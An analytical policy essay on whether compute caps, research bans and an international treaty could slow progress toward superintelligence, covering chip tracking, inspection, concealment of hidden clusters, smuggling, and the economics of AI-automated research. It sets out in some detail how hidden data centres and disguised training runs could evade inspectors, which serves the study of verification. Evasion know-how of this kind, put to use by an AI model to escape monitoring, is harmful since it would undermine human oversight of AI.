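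The compute used for notable models has grown by a factor of 4.1 a year, and *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggests that this growth, more than new discoveries, may account for most of the measured gains in efficiency. If so, g would fall once a cap stopped the growth. At g = 1.5, for example, the 10²⁴ cap would take more than 11 years to lose its hundredfold margin.

There are two reasons to expect less than that. Most proposals limit the compute used in each training run but not the total a company owns. A company with enough chips for 10²⁷ FLOP a year could legally do a thousand runs of 10²⁴, enough for many experiments. Anthropic kept most of its 2026 models below 10²⁶ and progressed quickly, but it had a lot of other compute for research. Lifland's proposal to cap the compute that companies spend on AI research would address this better.

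A cap also makes efficiency more valuable, since better algorithms become the main legal way to get ahead of a rival. A shortage of chips had a similar effect on OpenAI. For GPT-5 to continue the trend of earlier GPT models, its training would have required about 10²⁷ FLOP, according to Transformer. Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that such a run would have taken at least 200,000 of the roughly 500,000 chips OpenAI had in early 2025. OpenAI instead found ways to improve the model that needed less compute.

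A cap on single runs would probably reduce g, but nobody has measured by how much. I would not count on g falling below 3 while companies keep their research computers.

### Lowering the cap

Regulators can respond to better algorithms by lowering the cap, as the table above assumes. In principle, this works for as long as they can find the computers capable of reaching it. An Nvidia H100 chip can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and perhaps 40% of that in a real training run. Sixteen of them, which cost around $500,000 in 2025, would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, and few people would wait that long. But at g = 6, the cap has to fall to 1.7 × 10²³ within a year, which the same chips can reach in ten months. After three years it has to fall to 4.6 × 10²¹, which takes them about eight days.

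By then the rule would apply to universities and ordinary companies, many of them training models for harmless purposes. Lowering the cap would also not affect models that people have already downloaded. DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight Chinese model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, four times the proposed cap, and anyone with a copy could keep improving it with small amounts of further training unless the law forbade that too.

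### Restricting the research

MIRI's governance team accepts that better algorithms would make its compute cap less effective, so it also proposes restricting research. Its agreement would prohibit work that advances AI towards superintelligence or makes compliance harder to verify. Inspectors would rely partly on interviews and whistleblowers.

A ban on efficiency research would be expensive even if everybody obeyed it. Without it, at g = 6, a training run that costs $60 million this year would cost $10 million next year, and hospitals and small companies would gain as much from that as frontier laboratories. The ban would also prohibit some safety work, because a method for training models more reliably often makes them more capable.

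Enforcement depends on what kind of research produces the gains. If researchers can only tell which ideas matter by running large experiments, inspectors can watch the data centres, and they could do the same if AI systems took over most of the research. An idea that a graduate student can test on a few chips is much harder to stop, and it may spread without anyone publishing it. ChinaTalk lists several ways American methods reach China, including espionage, blog posts and talk at San Francisco house parties. Anthropic removed the explanation of its speed-up from METR's report, in part because it might show others how to achieve it.

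In 1979, the United States government obtained an injunction to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an explanation of how a hydrogen bomb works. It dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information. The bomb remained hard to build because it needs plutonium or enriched uranium, whereas a better training algorithm needs only chips, which many people already have.

Even an imperfect restriction could still be useful. If it cut g from 6 to 3, the 10²⁴ cap would last 4.2 years instead of 2.6, without inspectors having to read researchers' notes. Ending publication by the largest laboratories and limiting their big experiments might achieve a good part of that reduction. Stopping algorithmic progress completely would require the surveillance of individual researchers that worries Carlsmith, and I doubt that it would work for long.

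### A jump when the cap ends

Chips could accumulate under a cap, along with the unused algorithms that worry Larsen and colleagues. Developers might use both at once when the cap ended.

Suppose leading developers stop increasing the compute in their training runs for three years. Without the cap, that compute would have grown 4.1-fold a year and algorithms would have improved sixfold. Under the cap, algorithms improve only threefold a year, while factories go on making chips as before. These assumptions give the following growth over the three years:

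| | No cap | Just before the cap ends | Once developers use the stored chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute per run | 69 times | No growth | 69 times |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 216 times | 27 times | 27 times |
| Effective compute | About 14,900 times | 27 times | About 1,860 times |
| Delay compared with no cap | None | 2 years | 8 months |

In this example, the jump eliminates two thirds of the delay but still leaves developers behind where they would have been without a cap. They would get ahead of that point only if the cap had pushed so much effort into algorithms that these improved faster than before. The suddenness of the jump is the greater danger, because developers would skip the intermediate models in which they might have noticed problems. That is a serious loss if, like Amodei, they hope to learn about alignment from each generation.

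Chips may not accumulate as steadily as this. Companies would still want chips to serve customers, but a strict cap would remove one reason to buy more. But people can also redirect chips they bought for other purposes. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) argues that this happened after ChatGPT appeared in 2022. Factories were already making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mainly for games, and a vast amount of text was already digital. The world's AI computing capacity has grown a thousandfold since the start of 2022. That growth took more than four years, at about fivefold a year, so a large store of unused potential need not produce a sudden jump.

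OpenAI may have gone through a smaller version of this in 2026. The pseudonymous commenter gw (2026) suggests in *gw's Shortform* that the sudden fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss came from two years of accumulated research. In this account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem when it already had plenty of chips available. Pachocki's explanation, that long-term investment mattered more than automation, is compatible with this.

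Anthropic's figures allow a rough comparison. According to 机器之心, its loss fell from 0.279 in February 2025 to 0.250 in April 2026, and then to 0.225 by November. The yearly rate of decline rose from about 0.025 to 0.043, less than double, while Cotra and Denain found a sevenfold increase at OpenAI. The two companies test on different text, and Anthropic's last figure comes from an unreleased model, but this difference would be expected if OpenAI was working through a backlog. OpenAI's capability scores did not speed up as much as its loss improvements did, so the burst may have been milder than the loss curve suggests.

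Regulators could soften a jump by raising the cap in steps. If the cap quadrupled every six months, developers would need about a year and a half to use the 69-fold increase in the example, and examiners could test the models at each step. Examiners would not have that chance if a court struck down the cap or a treaty collapsed. The risk of a jump is therefore a better argument against a cap that governments are likely to abandon than against one they can lift gradually.

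## Whether a limit can be enforced in every country

A compute cap has to apply wherever there are enough chips to break it. Aaron Scher, David Abecassis, Peter Barnett and Brian Abeyta of MIRI's governance team show how this might work in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty with commentary. They imagine a coalition led by the United States and China, which other states would join, under pressure if necessary. An Executive Council, initially made up of those two countries, would make the main decisions by consensus, and a technical body would coordinate inspections.

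### The limits in the draft agreement

Anyone could train a model using less than 10²² FLOP without telling the coalition. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer would have to report the run beforehand and show inspectors all the code and data. An American and a Chinese inspector, both on site, would have to approve the run in writing. The developer could use only techniques on an approved list. The technical body could ask for copies of the partly trained model and stop the run if it looked dangerous.

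The draft limits any further training of existing models to 10²³ FLOP. By mid-2025, developers had trained 50 to 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP each and had published the parameters of many of them. Nobody can recall the published copies, so the draft only tries to stop people from improving them much.

Nobody could train a new model above 10²⁴ FLOP, apart from exceptions for such things as medical systems and self-driving cars. To keep large runs from happening out of sight, the draft also forbids clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalents (the computing capacity of 16 Nvidia H100 chips) outside monitored sites. MIRI's *Summary* compares this to the cluster at a well-funded university laboratory. If the chips use fast 8-bit arithmetic and run at half their top speed, 16 of them do about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so a secret run up to the cap would take

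10²⁴ / (1.6 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 6.3 × 10⁷ seconds, or two years

The earlier estimate of five years assumes slower 16-bit arithmetic and less efficient use of the chips. The same chips would reach 10²³ FLOP in 73 days, so a small group could take a published model and secretly break the rule on further training in that time. Much of a model's ability now comes from reinforcement learning, so this may be the easiest limit to break in a way that matters.

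Each country would have 120 days to find its larger clusters, put them in monitored sites and register them. The coalition would also track new chips from the factory to the data centre. MIRI's governance team thinks this is feasible now because so few companies are involved in making AI chips. Nvidia designs most of them, TSMC in Taiwan makes around 90% of the most advanced logic chips, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the lithography machines needed to produce those advanced chips. China has a growing supply chain of its own. The coalition would halt production at any factory it could not monitor.

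Under the draft, a country that suspected another of cheating could ask for a *challenge inspection*. The suspected country would have to open the site within 24 hours, and inspectors could search people and vehicles leaving in the meantime. But the Executive Council must approve each inspection by consensus, so the United States and China could each block inspections of their own sites, which is a serious weakness. The idea comes from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which gives a suspected country no right to refuse. Even under that convention, no country has ever used the procedure (Scher 2026, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*). In practice the two countries would have to rely on their own intelligence services, which they are expected to use under the draft anyway.

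Violators would first face sanctions, frozen assets and visa bans. If those failed, members could sabotage a project over the internet, seize its chips or, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. The other members would agree not to treat these actions as aggression. A small country might well believe the threat, but the United States and China could hardly carry it out against each other without risking nuclear war.

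This is a problem because an open violation could succeed quickly. If a government expelled the inspectors from a monitored site with 100,000 H100s, it could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in less than three hours and 10²⁶ in 12 days, long before sanctions hurt. The governance team accepts this danger so that people can go on using the chips. It mentions stronger remedies, such as switches that would let each power permanently disable the other's clusters, but leaves them out of the draft.

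### Which parts would work today

MIRI's governance team believes its draft plan as a whole would be technically sufficient if it were implemented today, but admits that governments lack the political will. The team is most confident about finding large data centres, which it thinks would take days or weeks, and about monitoring chip factories. It is less sure about small clusters and secret research. Remote monitoring through the chips isn't ready, so the plan relies on inspectors on site.

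Several developments would weaken the plan. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a dangerous model, and more efficient chips make a data centre easier to hide. New methods might let people train one model across many small clusters, or build AI with few if any special chips. The draft would restrict research on all of these.

The draft deals less well with AI systems that do AI research. It restricts training but lets people keep running existing models, because in August 2025 those models did not seem able to contribute much to building superintelligence. By late 2026, AI was doing a good deal of the research at the leading companies. A data centre that trained nothing could now run thousands of copies of a model, all looking for better algorithms, and inspectors would have to find out what the models were working on. The governance team warned that controls of this kind would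 be more invasive. The team's claim that the plan would suffice is therefore less convincing now than when it wrote the draft.

### Finding hidden chips

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) divide enforcement into three tasks: stopping misuse of registered chips, tracking new ones, and finding hidden ones. They expect the first two to remain feasible as the legal limit falls, since inspectors can switch off a site they don't trust and governments can halt a factory. Finding hidden chips gets much harder, because a smaller site looks more like any other building.

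| H100-equivalents at the site | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | When the draft expects to have such sites registered | What might give the site away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Day 1 | Large power lines and a huge cooling plant |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Day 1 | Cooling towers on an unusually small building |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 | Cooling equipment like that of a hospital or hotel |
| 100 | 4 months | Day 100 | Almost nothing, since it fits in a 12-metre container |
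| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 | Sales records and informants |

The best evidence for where detection fails comes from a program that recognises data centres in overhead images. It found every site that used more than 10 megawatts, enough to run roughly 10,000 H100s, and missed all four smaller ones. The sample is tiny, and intelligence agencies may do better than public researchers. Electricity records are also of limited use, because a steady load of 10 megawatts could equally come from a paper mill or a cryptocurrency mine.

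Sales records help show who owns the chips. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the rest, but that about a million would remain unaccounted for. A secret site with 10,000 H100s would need about 1% of those. It could exceed the 10²⁴ FLOP cap in little more than a day and complete a 10²⁶ FLOP run in four months. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody could rule out sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if someone worked hard to conceal them, though the largest would be difficult to hide.

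Governments are the most likely to keep a project secret, since they control their own police, customs and power grid. But the project would also need researchers, technicians and builders, any of whom might reveal it. The draft agreement offers asylum to whistleblowers and their families. Scher suggests also paying whistleblowers, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does. It gives informants 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

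Secret work on algorithms would be harder still to find. Scher cites an analysis of the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that about half were developed on fewer than eight H100-equivalents. Eight is half the number anyone could keep at home under the draft. The larger experiments that follow are easier to spot. Scher lists 28 ways to check that people obey a research ban, from interviews to sting operations. He guesses that making the research a crime would cut the effort going into it to between 1% and 10% of its former level, but he calls the figure speculative, and it applies to human researchers. If AI systems do the research, a government has to trust far fewer people to keep it secret.

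### Checking what the registered chips do

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six largely independent ways to check how a country uses thousands of chips over several months. Three of them rely on equipment:

- Security features in the chips keep a record of what they run.
- Network taps intercept the data that passes between chips, and inspectors compare it with what the operator declared.
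- Power meters and other sensors show roughly how much computing a site has done. Inspectors rerun samples of the declared work on computers they trust and see whether the results match.

The other three rely on people, through whistleblowing, interviews and espionage. Governments could start using these methods soon because the methods need little new technology, but nobody knows how well they would work against loyal staff. Baker and colleagues expect that cheats could get round the equipment until researchers have developed and tested it much further. They found a plausible solution to every technical problem they identified, but most of those solutions have not been built.

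Measurement would also have to be very accurate. A site with 10,000 H100s does about 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a month, so an illegal run of 10²⁴ FLOP would be only 4% of the total, and an inspector whose figures were off by 5% could miss it entirely. At a site with 100,000 chips, the run would be 0.4% of the total. A cruder method that avoids some of this problem is to require cables too slow for practical large-scale training. This would work with 2025 algorithms because training needs far more traffic between chips than running a finished model does.

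### Looser caps and easier enforcement

Other proposals set much higher limits. *A Narrow Path*, a 2025 plan by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* would ban training only above 10²⁷ FLOP. Koopmanschap and Barten also list *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) as proposing a ban above 10²⁵ FLOP. But that paper gives 10²⁵ only as an example of a level that would trigger closer scrutiny, and it proposes that an expert panel keep revising the limit.

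Two of these plans state cluster sizes in operations per second. At about 10¹⁵ operations a second for an H100, they convert as follows:

| | *An International Agreement* | *A Narrow Path* | Aguirre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring or licensing from | 10²² FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Ban on training above | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP |
| Largest cluster without monitoring or a licence | 16 H100s | About 100 | About 1,000 |
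| Largest legal cluster | No limit at monitored sites | About 10,000 | About 100,000 |
| Time for the largest unsupervised cluster to reach the ban | 2 years | About 300 years | About 30 years |

A 10²⁷ FLOP cap is far easier to enforce than a 10²⁴ cap, because even a hidden site with 10,000 H100s would need more than three years to exceed it. But the higher cap would hardly have held Anthropic back, since most of the company's 2026 models stayed below even 10²⁶ FLOP. The lower cap is far more restrictive, but inspectors would have to find much smaller sites to enforce it.

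### If only some countries comply

MIRI's governance team estimated that an American pause might gain around six months, based on the gap between American and Chinese models in October 2025. The team in effect assumed that Chinese companies would progress just as fast with nobody ahead of them.

ChinaTalk questioned that assumption in December 2026. Its estimate that China currently lags by six to seven months comes mainly from Epoch AI, which compares companies' model release dates. The real gap may be about two months longer, because American companies often delay releasing their best models. The estimate that China would lag by 13 to 14 months without American work to follow starts from IFP's calculation of how large a lead America's advantage in computing power should give it, based on past trends. ChinaTalk points out that, besides using distillation, followers save money by waiting,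 because they can buy older training data and practice tasks at a fraction of the original price.

On these figures, if the United States stopped completely, Chinese companies would take about 14 months to reach the present American level on their own, and perhaps only seven if American models stayed on sale for them to copy. Both estimates are rough because there is little evidence on how much this copying, known as distillation, helps.

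ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could slow down somewhat without an agreement and still stay ahead. If American companies merely held back each new model for another six months, Chinese companies would lose about six months of material to learn from, and the American lead might not shrink at all. This should reassure people who fear losing the race more than people who fear superintelligence itself, because a Chinese company could still build a superintelligence after the delay.

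Open-weight models make limits harder to enforce outside China too. Most Chinese companies publish their best models for anyone to download, according to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best of them, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models on sale. Epoch AI put the gap in hacking at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026). Governments that want to stop a dangerous ability from spreading therefore have a few months after it first appears in a closed model before people can get it anywhere, including in countries that signed no agreement.

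### Export controls and smuggling

The United States already tries to deny advanced chips to China, so its record gives some idea of how well a worldwide system might work. *An International Agreement* estimates, without giving a source, that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged the smuggling of computers with Nvidia chips at a Senate hearing on 3 December, as PBS News reported in *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026).

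Chinese companies have also legally rented chips in other countries. Since 19 November 2026, an American rule has required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply a lot of computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (November 2026). The Chinese developer Moonshot reportedly expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all access to these chips.

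Export controls have leaked badly but have probably still slowed China down, given how much more computing power American companies have. Slowing China down is enough for a policy that aims to preserve a lead. A ban on superintelligence would need much tighter control, because even the low estimate of smuggled chips would fill ten hidden sites with 10,000 chips each.

In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) propose checks that governments could introduce in about a year. The checks would show whether chips are still where they should be, whether the buyer or renter is genuine, and whether anyone is using the chips for a forbidden purpose. Officials, exporters or accredited auditors could carry out the checks, and an international agreement could later use the same system.

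### Auditing how companies divide their compute

A country that wanted to slow its own companies without capping individual training runs would need to know what they do with their chips. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, set out a method in November:

1. The company logs every job on its computers, with the chips and hours it used, who started it, and the code and data involved.
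2. AI systems and people sort the jobs into those that improve capabilities and those that don't. Work that helps both safety and capabilities counts as capabilities work.
3. Every two weeks, the company publishes the totals, along with descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects that it did not count as capabilities work.
4. An outside auditor checks the result.

In their example, a company uses 66% of its compute for capabilities research before pacing. Under pacing, it uses 20% for that research and 51% to serve customers. This would implement Lifland's proposal to cap the compute that companies use for AI research. The chips would also keep earning money, so companies might resist pacing less than a shutdown.

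Dean and Larsen admit that a company determined to cheat could defeat the basic method by doing research on undeclared computers or describing capabilities work as something else. They think extra measures could keep the error to about 6% even if a company cheated this way. If that means 6% of all its compute, a company that reported using 20% for capabilities might really be using 26%. A slowdown could still work with that error, since 26% is far below 66%. But the error would be too large for enforcing a strict cap on training runs, because 6% of a large company's compute is enough for many runs of 10²⁴ FLOP.

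The method also depends on courts. Dean and Larsen want the figures to appear in documents where a false statement carries real liability, such as financial disclosures. That might deter an American executive from lying, but the United States would have little reason to trust a Chinese company's figures unless American inspectors could check them.

### What happened with nuclear and biological weapons

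The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, has 191 parties. The International Atomic Energy Agency monitors more than 700 nuclear facilities under the treaty and has over 1,400 surveillance cameras. The treaty shows that rival powers can support intrusive inspections for decades. Most countries that could have built nuclear weapons have not done so.

India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons, and North Korea left the treaty and built them too, despite sanctions. The world has survived four extra nuclear states, but if MIRI is right about superintelligence, it would not survive one failure of a ban. The treaty also let the five existing nuclear powers keep their weapons, whereas a ban on superintelligence would mainly restrict the United States and China, the two countries that would have to enforce it.

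The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, is a closer comparison in one respect, because it bans a whole class of weapons for everyone, but it has no inspectorate. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. The case shows that a superpower can hide a large weapons programme, but also that informants can expose one that satellites miss.

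A large AI data centre would be easier to detect than a biological weapons laboratory, because it needs a great deal of power and chips from a handful of suppliers, while the laboratory can look like a vaccine factory. But the incentive to cheat would be much stronger with AI. Biological weapons were of doubtful military use and had no market, so countries lost little by giving them up, whereas governments and investors expect enormous benefits from more capable AI.

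### How governments could find out

Governments could test whether they can find hidden chips before signing a treaty. One team would set up and try to conceal sites with 100, 1,000 and 10,000 chips, and another would look for them using satellites, electricity records and informants. If the searchers regularly missed the largest sites, governments could not safely rely on a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP.

A company could also volunteer a data centre for a trial in which one team hides a run of 10²⁴ FLOP among ordinary work and inspectors try to find it. Baker and colleagues recommend pilot programmes and hostile testing of this kind. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues want the United States to speed up work on verification, even though they are unsure whether slowing AI is worthwhile. That is sensible because a government can't choose an agreement that nobody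 knows how to check.

The size of China's lag at the end of 2027 may partly show how China would do alone. ChinaTalk reports that Anthropic believes its new defences have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99%, though the company expects distillers to find ways round them. The new rule on rented chips took effect at about the same time. If both measures hold and ChinaTalk is right about how much Chinese companies depend on American work, the lag should grow from about seven months towards 13. If both hold and the lag is still seven months, Chinese companies depend on American work less than ChinaTalk thinks, and an American pause would gain correspondingly little time.

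## Whether physics, energy, chips or data will stop progress without a law

Even if inspectors can't find every hidden chip, progress might stop because developers run short of energy, chips or data. Nobody has to enforce a shortage, and no government can opt out of one. Whether a shortage would protect people depends on how capable machines are by the time it takes effect.

### What physics allows

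Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, worked out in 1961 that a computer must release a minimum amount of heat whenever it erases a bit of information:

minimum energy per erased bit = kT ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, about 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature the minimum is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, and a machine with the same power could erase at most

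20 / (2.9 × 10⁻²¹) ≈ 7 × 10²¹ bits a second

Estimates of how much the brain computes vary widely. In *When Will Computer Hardware Match the Human Brain?* (1998), the roboticist Hans Moravec compared the retina with computer-vision programs and estimated about 10¹⁴ operations a second for the whole brain. Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) gives 10¹⁶. Carlsmith compared several methods in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020) and thought 10¹⁵ was more likely than not to be enough. In *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated that simulating every neuron's firing would take 10¹⁸, and that including the electrical behaviour inside each neuron would take 10²².

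That last figure exceeds what Landauer's limit allows on 20 watts, even if each operation erases only one bit. Since a real brain runs on 20 watts, the figure must measure the computation needed to copy a brain in detail, which is much more than the computation needed to do what a brain does.

Suppose the brain does 10¹⁵ operations a second, as Carlsmith estimates, and each operation erases 1,000 bits. The brain then uses about 7,000 times Landauer's minimum energy. An Nvidia H100 chip does about as many operations a second but draws 700 watts, about 240,000 times the minimum. So chips could become far more efficient before they reached this limit. They also don't have to match the brain's efficiency, because a data centre can use a gigawatt, as much power as 50 million brains. Landauer's limit applies only to erasing information, so a computer that never erased any could in principle avoid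 it.

None of this shows how much intelligence extra computation brings. For hardware, though, it rebuts Kelly's suggestion that humans might already be near the maximum. The size of the birth canal and the energy available from food limit human brains but not computers.

In 2017, AI researchers wrote in the Asilomar AI Principles, a list of 23 guidelines, that without a consensus "we should avoid strong assumptions regarding upper limits on future AI capabilities." Conn (2017), in *How Smart Can AI Get?*, asked several experts about this principle. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, compared it with cryptography, where designers assume the worst case and lose little if they are wrong. Guruduth Banavar of IBM also supported it, but because he did not want anyone to put artificial limits on AI. Dan Weld of the University of Washington agreed with the wording but thought it distracted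 from nearer problems such as job losses. The principle is sensible advice for planning, but it is not evidence of where the limit lies.

### Four shortages on one scale

Shortages of electricity, chips, data and money would constrain AI long before Landauer's limit. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, so the table illustrates these constraints with training runs at least 10 and 1,000 times as large. It assumes H100 chips that work at 40% of their top speed, draw one kilowatt each including cooling, and cost $2 an hour to rent. It also assumes 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule of thumb.

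| | Run of 10²⁷ FLOP | Run of 10²⁹ FLOP | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 0.7 TWh | 69 TWh | 485 TWh used by all data centres in 2025 |
| Chips, for a six-month run | 160,000 | 16 million | 20.2 million frontier AI chips in the world |
| Text | 58 trillion tokens | 580 trillion tokens | About 300 trillion tokens of public human text |
| Rent for the chips | $1.4 billion | $140 billion | OpenAI's revenue of about $50 billion a year |

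A large company could manage the smaller run now. The larger one would strain all four resources at about the same point, though with newer chips it would need less electricity and money than these figures suggest. If the largest runs keep growing about fourfold a year, a developer that trains with 10²⁷ FLOP today would reach 10²⁹ in a little over three years, around the start of 2030. Epoch AI similarly concluded in *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024) that runs of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030, and expected electricity and chip production to be the tightest constraints.

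The International Energy Agency expects data centres to double their electricity consumption to 1,000 TWh by 2030, with AI accounting for about three quarters of the increase (Asianet Newsable, *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*, November 2026). New sites have to wait for grid connections and power equipment. Planned projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland would need far more power than the local grids can supply, and developers will not build all of them.

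This projection implies that growth in AI's computing power will slow markedly. If AI used 100 TWh in 2025, it would use almost 500 TWh in 2030, an increase of about 37% a year. If chips also become 40% more efficient each year, AI's total computing power would slightly less than double annually, whereas it has grown about fivefold a year since 2022. Electricity is therefore already starting to slow growth, but it would not stop developers from training a model of the present size, because a run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes less than 0.02% of the electricity data centres use in a year.

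*Chips.* Nvidia's revenue reached $115.8 billion in one quarter, twice as much as a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (November 2026). Some of the past growth was easy because factories could switch from other products to AI chips, according to Second Thoughts, which expects some of these advantages to run out. Once factories have switched, manufacturers have to build new ones, which takes years. The International Energy Agency already reports shortages of memory and of chip packaging, the step that joins processors and memory into a working unit.

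If the world's stock of AI chips doubles every year, a company with a fifth of them could do the larger run by the end of 2028, provided it used them for nothing else for six months. That would mean turning away its customers, so 2030 is more realistic.

*Data.* *Will We Run Out of Data?* (Villalobos et al., Epoch AI, 2024) estimates the stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens and projects that developers will have used all of it by some point between 2026 and 2032. But developers can train on the same text several times, and *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff et al., 2023) found that up to about four passes work nearly as well as new text. Four passes through the whole stock would be enough for a training run of about 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP, so text is probably not the first of the four resources to run out.

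Examples of good judgement are scarcer. Reinforcement learning needs a grader, and a computer can grade a proof or a program but cannot easily tell whether somebody has chosen a promising research direction. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues at METR added open-ended tasks to their tests of AI models. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, while some of their other abilities continued to improve exponentially. If any natural limit already holds AI below human level, it is probably the lack of feedback on judgement.

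Developers may find a way around the data limit. People learn judgement from far less experience than any model receives, so the limit comes from current training methods, not the amount of data that exists.

Money could run short first, since investors can change their minds within weeks. In spring 2026, Todd calculated in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, had grown 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing eightfold a year. More revenue pays for more chips, which produce better models and so more revenue. But by the end of November, OpenAI's annualised revenue had barely changed in two months, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (December 2026). Its adjusted operating loss in the third quarter was $10.9 billion, slightly more than its revenue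 of $10 billion, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (November 2026).

Companies have filled the gap by borrowing. The largest cloud companies were on track to sell more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026, according to Reuters' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (November 2026). If lenders withdrew in 2027, training runs could stop growing that year, well below 10²⁹ FLOP. But whoever bought a failing company's chips could keep using them.

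### Whether AI research could outrun the shortages

A developer that cannot get more chips can still look for better algorithms. Algorithmic improvements have recently contributed about as much each year as a sixfold increase in compute would, although researchers found many of them while their compute was also growing. If AI systems do more and more of the research, each improvement in their software could make them better at finding the next one.

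Economists describe this with a growth model. Let A be the quality of the software, meaning how much capability a developer gets from a given amount of compute, and R the research effort. Then

(dA/dt) / A = A^(−β) × R^λ

The left side is the growth rate of A. The exponent β shows how quickly new ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. The exponent λ shows how much adding research effort helps. It is usually below 1 because added researchers partly duplicate others' work.

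If AI does the research, and research effort rises in proportion to software quality, R can be replaced by A:

(dA/dt) / A = A^(λ − β)

Growth then speeds up if λ is greater than β, and slows down if it is smaller. The values below are invented.

| | Growth rate once A is 10 times as high | Once A is 100 times as high |
|---|---|---|
| λ = 0.6, β = 0.4 | 1.6 times the original rate | 2.5 times |
| λ = 0.5, β = 0.5 | Unchanged | Unchanged |
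| λ = 0.4, β = 0.6 | 0.63 times | 0.40 times |

In the first row, A becomes infinite after 2.8 years if it starts out growing at a sixfold yearly rate. That cannot happen, so something the model leaves out must stop the growth first.

Even fully automated research can slow down if ideas get harder to find fast enough, as Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) show in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. So it doesn't follow, as the mathematician I. J. Good claimed in 1965, that once a machine could design better machines, there would "unquestionably be an intelligence explosion". The paper examines *self-sustaining acceleration*, in which progress keeps speeding up with a fixed number of human researchers and a fixed amount of compute. In older industries, from farming to semiconductors, improvements made further progress harder, and companies needed ever more researchers to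 keep up the pace. Past studies of AI algorithms suggest the same pattern if one leaves out AI's own help with research.

Cunningham and colleagues then make a rough estimate that includes that help, measuring capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index. In their model, acceleration becomes self-sustaining if each extra point on the index makes AI research at least 15% more productive. Based on engineers' reports, they estimate that the gain has been about 9% per point since coding agents arrived. Over ten points, that makes research 2.4 times as productive, short of the fourfold increase needed for self-sustaining acceleration. But the gain per point has been rising. In a note for METR (2026), two members of the group call the estimate very loose and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

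### Experiments need compute

The strongest reason to doubt the first row of the table is that researchers need compute to test their ideas. Without spare chips, a million AI researchers would spend most of their time waiting to run experiments.

The model can include this. Suppose research effort combines AI labour M and compute for experiments E:

R = M^s × E^(1 − s)

where s is the weight of labour. If E stays fixed while M rises with A, growth accelerates only if s × λ is greater than β. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, labour would need a weight of more than two thirds. And if thinking cannot replace experiments at all, R stops rising as soon as every chip is busy, and growth slows from then on.

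AI progress could continue despite a limited supply of chips. Better algorithms let the same chips run more experiments, better researchers waste fewer experiments, and better AI earns money to buy more chips. But better algorithms won't help in this way if researchers can only learn what they need from models close to the size of the best ones, because those experiments will still require a lot of computing power.

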